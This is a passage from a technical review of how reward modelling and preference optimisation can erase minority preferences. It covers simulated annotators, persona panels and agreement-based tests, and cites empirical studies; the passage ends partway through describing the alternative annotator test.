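Hidden context can come from the question raters were asked, as well as from differences between raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset in which raters had compared some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chat model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 4% of these prompts, and the model trained only on helpfulness labels did so for 52%. A model trained on both sets, without information about which question each rater had answered, did so for 25%.

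Simulated labels have hidden contexts too. Constitutional AI drew a principle at random for each label but did not include it in the reward model's training data. Two labels on similar pairs of responses could therefore conflict because they were based on different principles. If the reward model then scores the responses in such pairs almost equally, the small margin may look like evidence of a divided public when it actually reflects conflict between the developer's own principles.

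### Values from the pretrained model

Pretraining can also affect a margin. Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model already trained on a vast amount of text and training it further on preference pairs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

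The researchers then compared the ranks of words from two lists developed by psychologists. Words for agency concern individual goals, such as success and skill, and words for communion concern relationships, such as love and friendship. The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The difference was moderate, and both families still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, and the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

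These ten models differ in their preference data as well as their starting point, so comparing them alone doesn't show where the difference comes from. Christian and colleagues looked at one Llama and one Gemma model before any reward training and found the same pattern in the probabilities these models assigned to the same words. The pattern also appeared in versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

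They then trained reward models from the two starting points, using the same preference data and training settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed during the first third of training, but never closed. To check whether this depended on the data, they repeated the training with a second, non-overlapping dataset in four sizes, from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. Which dataset they used made little difference. The amount of data mattered more, and closing most of the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs.

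Even that many pairs didn't close the gap between either of them and a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Two existing reward models trained on over 630,000 pairs also still differed strikingly, though their training method is designed to preserve more of the original language model.

Because the data and settings were identical, the remaining differences must come from the starting models. The experiment is less informative about how much this matters in conversation, because the answers were single words and the reward models that the team trained itself were small, with two or three billion parameters. Earlier work by some of the same researchers did find similar patterns in longer answers. If the effect carries over to full replies, two developers starting from different models could train on the same votes about whether someone should move away for a better job or stay near their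 parents, and end up with reward models that favor different answers.

Simulated labels could make such a lean harder to correct. Human votes can move a reward model away from what its starting model favours, but a simulated annotator from the same model family may favour the same things, and its labels would then reinforce the lean. This risk is plausible, but Christian and colleagues did not compare human labels with simulated ones. A developer can check for a lean by repeating their experiment, training two reward models on the same labels from different starting models. If the two favour different responses to a prompt, the labels were not enough to determine the preference, even if each model scores its preferred response much higher.

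## What optimisation does to a minority preference

A reward margin affects users only through the chat model that a developer trains with it. If the penalty for drifting from the reference model has a small weight $\beta$, that training can turn a 70% preference into a near-certainty, even when the labels are accurate.

### From a margin to a policy

A chat model's policy is the probability it gives to each possible response. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective, which DPO also builds on, is

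$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the response's probability before this phase of training and $r(x,y)$ is its score. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Halpern and colleagues define $\beta$ the other way round, so a large value in their survey means strong optimisation.)

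The denominator cancels when we compare two responses $A$ and $B$ with a reward margin of $\Delta$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)} \cdot e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model writes the two cat replies equally often, so the first factor is 1. A reward model that fits an average label of $q$ has a margin of $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, and the odds become

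$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training therefore raises the odds in the labels to the power $1/\beta$. The table shows how often the trained model would write the shorter reply, which three people in ten prefer. The last column uses the hard-label margin of 3.91 from the previous section.

| $\beta$ | Individual human votes (70% for the longer reply) | Simulator's soft label (95%) | Simulator's repeated hard label |
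|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 6 trillion | 1 in about $10^{17}$ |

At $\beta = 1$, the simulator causes the whole loss, because human votes would have kept the shorter reply at 30%. At $\beta = 0.5$, optimisation roughly halves that share, and the simulator removes nearly all of the rest. At $\beta = 0.1$, optimisation alone almost eliminates the shorter reply. It would appear about once in 4,800 replies with human votes and once in 6 trillion with the simulator, a difference no user could notice.

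*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of $\beta$ as 0.01 to 0.1, which is low. A developer who replaces a simulated annotator with human votes but keeps $\beta$ in this range shouldn't expect the shorter reply to come back.

The simulator can still matter at $\beta = 0.1$ when opinion is nearly even. If people split 52 to 48, a model trained on their votes gives the less popular response 31% of the time, while a model trained on a soft label of 95% for the more popular response almost never gives it. The simulator can also pick the wrong side. If seven people in ten prefer the longer cat reply but the simulator gives the shorter one a probability of 60%, the trained model writes the shorter reply 98% of the time.

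These figures describe the policy that training would reach if it fully succeeded, but real training usually stops earlier. Some developers also leave out the penalty. Liu and colleagues left it out by default in their experiments with model judges because the penalty didn't improve performance. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, even if people prefer it by 51 to 49.

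### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. It attributes this to the penalty, as do Slocum and colleagues. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that the pressure towards collapse comes from maximising the average reward, and that the penalty only opposes it. The formula supports this second account, since a heavier penalty always moves the policy back towards the reference model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the objective as a whole, because in common settings its optimal policy is narrow whatever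 algorithm the developer uses.

Xiao and colleagues are right that the penalty ties the policy to the reference model, which may not reflect what people want. Suppose the reward model is perfect and $\beta = 1$, but the reference model writes the longer cat reply 99 times for every shorter one. The trained model writes the longer one 231 times for every shorter one. The distortion can also help a minority. If the reference model writes the shorter reply 90% of the time, the trained model still writes it 79% of the time, although most people prefer the longer one.

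Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided reference models are by sampling two responses to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. One response was often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much less extreme. This comparison probably exaggerates the imbalance, because the probability of an exact text shrinks with every word, so a particular long reply is nearly always less probable than a particular short one. A model may still write long replies often, since there are many ways to word them. The relevant measure for a minority preference is how often the model writes the preferred kind of reply.

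There is direct evidence that preference training narrows what models write. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, and it kept using the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites an earlier finding that models trained with RLHF can express only a limited range of political views. Neither result separates the effect of one-sided labels from that of optimisation.

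### Training that keeps the shares

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which is larger for responses the model rarely gives. Averaged over responses, the bonus is the policy's entropy, a measure of its variety. A short calculation shows why this works. Let $Z = \sum_{y} e^{r(x,y)}$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \log Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(y \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{Z}\right)$$

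Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, the objective is highest when the last term is zero, which happens when each response's probability is $e^{r}/Z$. With only the two cat replies and a margin of 0.85, the probabilities are 70% and 30%. Xiao and colleagues call the method preference matching, and prove that its regulariser is the only one with this property, apart from added terms that don't affect the result.

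The proof assumes that the chat model can represent any set of probabilities and that training finds the best one. Preference matching reproduces the reward model's shares, which match the public's only if the labels were accurate. With the simulator's soft labels, it reproduces a split of 95 to 5.

The method also treats every wording as a separate response. If there were 1,000 ways to word the longer reply and ten to word the shorter one, longer replies would outnumber shorter ones by 233 to 1 instead of seven to three. Meaningless strings are a worse problem because there are far more of them than sensible ones. When Xiao and colleagues applied the method directly to OPT-1.3B, a small language model, the model's perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF (lower perplexity generally means more natural text). So they restricted the new bonus to responses that are reasonably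 probable under the reference model, and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

This version brought the chat models closer to their reward models. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, the gap fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64 for Llama and from 6.81 to 7.08 for OPT. The Llama model's responses more than doubled in length, and their entropy unexpectedly fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method rewards variety.

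The OPT figure also overstates the gain for minorities. It comes from a run with $\beta = 0.1$, and the researchers divided the rewards by $\beta$ before measuring the match. After that division, a perfect match for the cat replies would mean odds of 4,800 to 1. The researchers defend the division as a way to calibrate an imperfect reward model. With $\beta = 1$, where dividing changes nothing, the gap for OPT fell from 1.17 to 0.89.

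Slocum and colleagues instead split the penalty into two parts, one for losing variety and one for writing text that the reference model finds improbable. With separate weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the odds between two responses become

$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha} \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Ordinary RLHF is the case where $\alpha = \beta$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ preserves the shares in the labels and weakens the reference model's influence. Even if the reference model favours the longer cat reply by 99 to 1, the trained model would still write the shorter one 21% of the time.

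In tests on a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, this training gave more varied responses at a given quality than DPO with a higher sampling temperature. But quality eventually fell as variety rose, and the best settings lay between ordinary training and full proportionality. Slocum and colleagues suggest rater error may be one reason. If everyone prefers the same response but raters click the wrong one 20% of the time, a proportional model gives the unwanted response 20% of the time, while strong optimisation removes it.

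### What changed in models trained on American and German ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how the handling of human ratings affects the trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. They then fine-tuned seven small open models, mostly with DPO, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

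The raters' country made no significant difference to any of the five ratings, but other traits did. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. The paper describes this as men finding responses 18% less toxic, which overstates the difference. If 40% of women called a response toxic, 18% lower odds would mean about 35% of men did.

The trained models also differed slightly depending on who supplied the ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and 0.046 higher for models trained on White raters' ratings than for those trained on Black raters'.

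The results for emotional awareness are hard to interpret because a language model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring. A model trained on Black raters' feedback may have learned what those raters consider emotionally aware, while GPT-4o-mini may apply a standard closer to White raters'. Two human experts agreed with its scores about 85% of the time on 50 responses, but this doesn't show whose standard it applies.

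The way the ratings were handled had larger effects than the choice of raters. The table shows how much each version of the training data reduced toxicity compared with the original models.

| Rating scale | Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Five points | Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Three points | Keep every rating | 0.225 |
| Two points | Keep every rating | 0.198 |
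| Five points | Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Five points | Use the most common rating | 0.158 |
| Five points | Use one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Five points | Keep only unanimous items | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is useful information. Part of the difference has simpler causes. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many training examples as one label per item, and raters agreed unanimously on only about one item in seven. Majority voting also works poorly with three raters and five options, since all three often choose different options. The researchers broke these ties at random, which may be why majority voting did little better than using one rater.

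Averaging is fairer to compare with majority voting because both give one label per item. It did considerably better, perhaps because a dissenting rating still changes the average. For example, ratings of 4, 4 and 1 have a majority label of 4 but an average of 3.

Keeping disagreement in the training data did not clearly reduce models' general knowledge. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, models trained on every rating scored between 1.8 points lower and 2.5 points higher than before. Toxicity fell by 0.243 when reducing it was the only aim, but by 0.159 when models were also trained for emotional awareness. Emotional awareness improved no more with both aims than when it was the only aim.

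The experiment supports keeping dissenting ratings as a way to make a model less toxic. It doesn't show that the dissenters got responses they preferred, because the main outcome was a single toxicity score for everyone.

### When the trained model supplies the next round's data

Developers often train in rounds. The model from one round may write the next round's candidates, label them, or become the next reference model. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, people vote again on the cat replies in every round, and each round uses the previous round's model as its reference. Each round then multiplies the odds of the longer reply by 7/3, so $n$ rounds have the same effect as one round at $\beta = 1/n$.

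If the trained model also labels the pairs from the second round on, and picks each reply as often as it writes it, every round squares the odds.

| Round | Longer reply, with new human votes | Longer reply, with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | 93% | 97% |
| 4 | 97% | 99.9% |

Training also narrows the range of candidate responses. With human votes, the chance that four sampled responses include a shorter reply falls from 94% before training to 76% after the first round and 26% after the third. Eventually raters would hardly ever see the shorter reply that three in ten of them want. A developer can prevent the effect from compounding from round to round by keeping the original reference model, and can restore the missing candidates by asking the model for varied responses.

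Whether this calculation applies to real training is conjecture, especially its assumption that a model judges the same way it writes. Parts of the loop do exist. In Skywork's pipeline, described in the previous section, the best reward model so far helps decide which labels the next one learns from. Liu and colleagues studied a longer chain, from a large model's scores through smaller judges to chat models.

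During optimisation, when the judges gave scores without reasoning first, their scores for the chat models kept rising while the large model's scores began to fall. Optimisation had exploited the difference between each judge and the large model it was meant to imitate. But the chat models didn't supply data for another round, and no people rated the responses, so the experiment can't show how fast a human minority's preference would disappear.

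### When one answer is better

Matching the public's shares is sometimes a bad goal. Suppose one rater in ten would prefer a model to help with a dangerous request. A model that matched this share would help one time in ten, so someone who asked ten times would have a 65% chance of getting help at least once. Strong optimisation towards refusal is useful here, provided refusal is the right choice. Xiao and colleagues likewise want matching only for prompts with no single correct answer, where the response depends on opinion or preference. A developer therefore has to decide which prompts those are, and labels from a simulated annotator that always sides with the majority are little help in deciding.

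Even for matters of taste, matching the split in preferences means fewer people get the reply they prefer. If the model always gives the longer cat reply, 70% of people get their preferred reply. If it gives the longer reply to a random 70% of users and the shorter one to the rest, only 58% do ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). The minority gets its preferred reply 30% of the time instead of never, but the majority now misses out 30% of the time.

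*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) raises a related objection about contested values. A model's answers may together reflect a whole population, but each user sees only one of them and never learns that other reasonable people disagree. On such questions, a single answer that sets out the disagreement can serve people better than different answers given at random. The grieving owner needs one reply, and the model has to know something about the person asking to choose the right one.

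## Asking the simulated annotator to speak as a particular group

A developer can repeat persona prompting with different descriptions until the answers cover a whole population. For the cat replies, the model might answer once as a reserved widower in his seventies, once as a student who lives with her parents, and so on. This set of imitated raters is called a persona panel. It is the most direct remedy for lost minority preferences because it needs no new human raters and lets some labels differ from the majority's.

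### How a persona panel works

The developer first chooses which traits to describe, such as age, religion and education. This choice limits which minorities can appear, since a panel defined by age and gender can't represent a preference that varies with religion. Next, the developer decides how many personas should have each combination of traits. Population totals for single traits don't show how many older people are also devout, for example, so developers can copy whole combinations from individual census or survey records. For each persona, the model then receives the description, the prompt and both responses, and picks a response.

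The last step is to combine the labels or keep them separate. Let $w_g$ be group $g$'s share of the population and $\hat q_g$ the share of that group's personas that choose the longer cat reply. The panel's estimate for the whole population is

$$\hat q = \sum_g w_g\, \hat q_g$$

The developer can use $\hat q$ as a soft label or train a separate reward model on each group's labels. A majority vote would discard the panel's dissent, just as it does with human raters. Accurate population shares don't help if the $\hat q_g$ are wrong.

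Researchers still build such panels. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026) draws a varied panel from 1,000 personas to rate screen designs. Each persona rates a design independently, then revises its rating after seeing the others' opinions, and the method combines the results into one weighted score. The paper correctly argues that asking one judge repeatedly reduces random variation without covering a wider range of users. But the revision and the single score can remove some of the dissent that the panel was meant to add.

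### A preference dataset made by personas

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) created a public dataset of 317,200 preference pairs without collecting any preferences from people. They built 1,586 personas by taking traits from individual US census survey records, adding personality scores, values and habits, and using GPT-4 to fill in further details and remove inconsistent profiles. The prompts were 3,868 questions from PRISM that GPT-4 classified as controversial.

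GPT-4 answered each question without seeing a persona, then rewrote the answer to suit one. The dataset records the rewritten answer as the one the persona prefers. When GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in the persona's role, it chose the rewritten one 96% of the time, but this figure measures the model's agreement with its own guess about what such a person would like.

With this design, the dataset also never records the original answer as the preferred one. If GPT-4's first answer to the grieving owner were the longer cat reply, the dataset would record everyone as preferring something else, including the seven people in ten who like it. And since each persona compares the original with its own rewritten version, the pairs don't show how a population would divide over the same two responses.

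The researchers checked the role-playing against people by asking 80 paid participants to imitate 20 of the personas and choose between responses. GPT-4's agreement with them was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the researchers concluded that such role-playing could be used to test alignment methods without human participants. But the participants were role-playing too, so a stereotype they shared with GPT-4 would raise the agreement. A young participant who imitates a reserved widower may pick the shorter cat reply for the same reason GPT-4 does, even if most reserved widowers would want the longer one.

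### Tests against real raters

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on chat responses. Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants returned, talked to four chat models side by side, and ranked the conversations. GPT-4o then ranked the same conversations in the role of each participant. Its prompt included the person's traits, their own description of their values, and what they had said they wanted from an AI.

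GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Participants' own scores and rankings agreed on the favourite in 68.8% of cases. Some of GPT-4o's improvement over guessing may not come from the profiles. People and the simulation both tended to choose longer and more specific responses, so a judge that ignored the profile could also beat 25%. GPT-4o also ranked the first conversation best 33.8% of the time and the last one best 15.0% of the time, although the order was random.

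Summed over everyone, the simulated rankings gave the four models almost the same relative strengths as the human rankings, with a correlation of 0.99. Four models is a small sample for a correlation, and the simulation swapped the top two, but it clearly captured the average preference. However, it predicted the wrong favourite for six in ten people.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared persona labels with individual human ratings on five tasks. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B, the best overall of the four models tested. Errors are in points on the rating scale, which ran from 1 to 3 for safety and from 1 to 5 for the other tasks.

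| Task | Correlation with human ratings | Average error of persona labels | Average error of always giving the mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of comments | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Politeness of emails | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Safety of chatbot replies | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Doctors' communication with patients | 0.23 | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| Toxicity of comments | 0.41 | 0.93 | 1.05 |

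On politeness and doctors' communication, the persona labels were further from people's ratings than a single average score given to every text. The politeness labels had the highest correlation, so the model often put emails in the right order but used the scale differently from the raters. That error matters less when a developer only needs to know which of two texts is better. On safety, the error was small but the correlation was weak. A model can get a small error on a three-point scale by usually giving the most common rating, without identifying which replies a particular rater would consider harmful.

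The researchers then added persona labels to the human ratings and trained a smaller model to predict individual raters. Its predictions improved for offensiveness and safety, little if at all for politeness, and not at all for doctors' communication, where ratings depend on people's own experience of health care. Personas chosen at random helped more than personas chosen to add disagreement, which suggests that at least part of the benefit came from having more labels rather than from the personas' viewpoints. Xu and colleagues advise using synthetic labels sparingly for judgments that depend on personal experience, and never as a substitute for diverse human labels.

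### No movement from the default answer

Comparing persona labels with the average rating doesn't show whether the persona changed anything, because the same model might have done as well without one. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having two small open models answer 31 questions from the World Values Survey on behalf of more than 2,300 American respondents, once with up to eight of the respondent's traits in the prompt and once with none.

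Llama 2 13B gave the respondent's actual answer 37.0% of the time without the persona traits and 36.6% with them. Qwen3 4B went from 39.1% to 39.8%. Random guessing would score 27.3%. Neither change was statistically significant. The persona made little difference on most questions, and the largest changes came from a few.

The paper concludes that personas disproportionately distort the answers of underrepresented groups. The largest changes tended to occur in small groups, but they went in both directions. Llama's accuracy for people who had never had a job fell from 39.2% to 30.6%, while Qwen's accuracy for farm owners rose from 33.6% to 39.5%. The sample had only four farm owners, so that rise amounts to about seven answers. Both models also became two to three percentage points more accurate for respondents with the least education. Results for small groups vary more by chance, and each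 model answered each question only once per prompt. The study is therefore better evidence that personas are unreliable for small groups than that they generally reduce accuracy for them.

Describing the participants to the model also made little difference when the choices were matters of taste. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) collected 29 real studies in which 2,073 people chose between designs, mostly for websites and apps. They had GPT-4.1 simulate the participants in all 78 choices. In the main version, the prompt described the whole audience, including its mix of ages, education and personalities, and the model produced answers for 20 participants at a time. The simulated shares differed significantly from the real ones in 44% of the choices. Without any of those details, the figure was 46%, and the other measures hardly changed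 either. With the newer GPT-5.2, the figure fell to 38%, which was not a significant improvement.

This experiment compared detailed and bare descriptions of an audience, so it doesn't show whether detail matters when the model imitates one person at a time. But if describing the person has no effect, using a panel of 1,000 personas is the same as asking the default annotator 1,000 times.

### Movement towards a stereotype

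A persona can also change the answer too much. Suppose a population has two equal groups, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B prefer the longer cat reply. Group membership then explains 4% of the variance in people's choices, by the formula used in the earlier example of sexist tweets. Now suppose the model has learned each group's majority preference and every persona follows it. All of A's personas choose the longer reply and all of B's choose the shorter one, so group membership explains 100% of the variance. The panel's overall estimate is still correct, at 50%, and the panel matches more individuals than a default annotator that always picks the longer reply (60% against 50%). But it no longer represents the 40% of each group who disagree with their group's majority.

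In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured this exaggeration in two large surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries. Four models answered as real respondents. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variance in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variance in the simulated answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% for people and 60–69% for the models.

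These are the most extreme cases, and the typical (median) exaggeration with Claude Sonnet 4.6 giving single answers was 8 percentage points on the American survey and 11 on the international one. Larger models were no better than the smallest. The exaggeration would still mislead a developer who used a panel to find out which groups want what. When Chen and colleagues asked which group held an attitude most strongly, the models named the wrong one at least half the time.

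The same simulated panel can stereotype on some questions and fail to change its answers with the assigned traits on others. A person's politics is a strong clue to their views on gender roles, so a model may rely on it too heavily, but a list of traits gives almost no clue to which web page layout they would like. In preference data, a panel might therefore exaggerate divisions over politics and religion and miss most of those over length, tone and format.

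### Too little variety among similar people

Even a persona that leans the same way as its group usually gives one answer where real people with the same traits would give several. If 30% of every group prefers the shorter cat reply, then 30% of each group's personas should choose it. If every persona picks its group's more popular reply, none will choose the shorter one, and adding more personas with the same traits would only repeat the same label.

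Kuric and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's choices were much more uniform than people's when it imitated one participant at a time. The entropy of its choices (0 for unanimity, 1 for an even split) averaged 0.28, compared with 0.86 for people. In a choice between two designs, these values correspond to splits of about 95 to 5 and 72 to 28. The simulated shares differed significantly from the real ones in 91% of choices, about twice as often as when one prompt described the whole audience. When asked to simulate 20 participants together, the model gave more varied choices than people did, with an entropy of 0.93, but its most popular design was also people's favourite in only 53% of choices.

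Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, gave Llama 2 13B the backgrounds of the people who had labelled two datasets. In one, three Muslims or immigrants and three people with a Western background had checked tweets about Brexit for hate speech. Agreement among these six people was 0.35, where 0 is chance. Agreement among the model's six personas was between 0.58 and 0.81, and higher temperatures lowered it, but not to the human level. In the other dataset, on abuse of chatbots, the personas also agreed more than the people did, except at the highest temperature.

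In the chatbot dataset, seven of the eight people were closest to the same persona, a white British woman called Olivia. Six of the eight personas matched nobody. For the Brexit tweets, the persona of a male Muslim migrant was closest to two people from the Western group. Part of this mismatch may come from the question, which in one of the paper's sample prompts is whether a tweet expresses hate towards Brexit, not whether it is hate speech about immigrants. Llama 2 is also an old model. But the result shows why a developer can't assume that naming a group in the prompt will produce labels that represent that group's views.

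### Why traits predict preferences weakly

Better role-playing would not remove all of these errors, because traits only weakly predict an individual's preferences, even in human data. In studies described earlier, raters' traits explained 2–8% of the variance in their labels. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the differences between annotators. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites a finding that individual differences often exceed group differences.

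Chen and colleagues also estimated how well traits could predict answers without a language model. A standard statistical model trained on thousands of real Americans' answers used seven traits to predict other respondents' answers and was right 62% of the time. Using a simple table to look up the most common answer among similar people was right 59% of the time, and the best language model only equalled this. On the international survey, the table was right 39% of the time and the language models between 17% and 28%. Some of the personas' errors therefore come from the limits of demographic data, but on the international survey the language models also failed to use information that the traits provide.

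Traits are only loosely connected to the reasons for a choice. Whether someone wants a short reply about the death of their cat may depend on how long ago it died, how they usually deal with grief, and how many cheerful chatbot messages they have already read that day. Adding traits to the description doesn't supply these reasons, and each added trait leaves fewer people in the human data who match it. Eight traits with four possible values each have 65,536 combinations, so even a large survey will contain hardly anyone who matches a given persona on all eight.

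A person's earlier choices are more informative. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gave language models up to eight preference labels from a particular rater, sometimes with the rater's spoken explanations, and asked them to predict that rater's label on a new pair. This raised accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over the same kind of judge without the examples, and the explanations helped most. However, the method worked less well for raters who often disagreed with the consensus, and these are the people whose preferences a developer is most likely to lose.

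### Where personas are useful

Personas work better when the goal is an overall distribution. When Chen and colleagues asked the models for the probability of each answer instead of a single choice, the simulated distributions for the American survey were very close to the real ones. The average distance was between 0.01 and 0.02 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, compared with 0.06 to 0.09 for single answers. A developer who wants a rough estimate of national opinion on a familiar topic could reasonably start with this method. Familiarity probably matters because people have answered these survey questions for years, while there is no published poll on a new pair of chat responses.

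Personas also improve when they include what people think. *PLURAL* (2026) generates preference data from real people's answers to a values survey. In a test for India, these data aligned a model with people's values better than data from invented Indian personas did. Someone's answer about the importance of religion is far more relevant to a reply about grief than their age or income is.

For some purposes, a persona doesn't have to be accurate. To test whether a training method can serve users with conflicting preferences, a researcher can invent the preferences and check whether the method recovers them. This is the best use of the PERSONA dataset. A developer can also have personas write candidate responses for human raters to compare. Devout raters can reject a persona's clumsy attempt at a religious reply, whereas an inaccurate label from a persona would go straight into the training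 data.

### Who can check the panel

Suppose a developer's panel includes devout personas, and most of them prefer the religious reply to the grieving user. Devout people may share that preference, or the personas may be repeating a stereotype. To find out, the developer has to ask devout people about the same replies, but once the developer has their labels, the panel adds nothing on that pair. People imitating the personas can't settle the question, and neither can a second language model.

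Agreement with the general public doesn't show that a simulated annotator represents a small group accurately, because that group's labels hardly affect the overall figure. To check this, the developer needs enough labels from the group itself. Estimating how the group splits on one pair of responses to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 of its members.

A developer can partly avoid this circularity by collecting a group's labels on some pairs, measuring the panel's errors there, and using statistical methods to correct its labels on the rest. This works only if the errors are similar on both sets of pairs. In the studies above, the errors varied greatly from one question to the next, and the largest exaggerations were about attitudes that people associate with identity. A panel that matches devout raters on recipes and travel plans may still misrepresent them on grief, so the developer's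 sample has to include the subjects on which the group is most likely to differ.

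## Tests for replacing human raters, and what they miss

Developers usually check a simulated annotator by counting how often it agrees with human raters. On pairs that divide the raters, this count goes up when the annotator ignores the minority's preferences.

### Why agreement rewards the majority's answer

Suppose a share $s$ of people, more than half, prefers the longer cat reply, and an annotator picks that reply with probability $q$. The chance that the annotator matches a randomly chosen person is

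$$qs + (1-q)(1-s)$$

Since $s$ is larger than $1-s$, raising $q$ always raises the score. An annotator that always picks the longer reply therefore scores highest, matching a share $s$ of people. An annotator that reproduces the public's split ($q = s$) scores only $s^2 + (1-s)^2$, the same as another randomly chosen person.

| People who prefer the longer reply | Agreement of an annotator that always picks it | Agreement of another random person |
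|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |

The gap between the last two columns is $(2s-1)(1-s)$, which is largest, at 12.5 points, when opinion splits 75 to 25. Correcting for chance widens the gap. If guessing would give 50%, then 70% and 58% become 0.40 and 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model that agrees with people more often than they agree with each other may therefore be making fewer careless mistakes than they do, or leaving out the minority's preferences, and the agreement score is the same either way.

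Comparing the model with the majority's label inflates its score further. On the 70–30 pair, the model that imitates the majority then scores 100%, while a random person scores 70%. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, avoided this kind of unfair comparison by scoring each LLM judge and a held-out human rater against the same average of two other human raters. Across 42 judges and material in eight languages, the judges agreed with one another on subjective criteria as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58–66% as much as people agreed with one another. Most of that gap disappeared on the one criterion with a verifiable answer.

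### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a more careful check of whether a model represents a group of raters at least as well as a member of that group does. The model and at least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them. The test then has five steps.

1. Leave out one rater, $j$. For each item, compute the share of the remaining raters whose label matches the model's, and the share whose label matches rater $j$'s.
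2. Give the model a point if its share is at least as high as rater $j$'s, and give rater $j$ a point if the reverse is true. In a tie, both get one. The averages over all items are $\rho_j^f$ for the model and $\rho_j^h$ for the rater.
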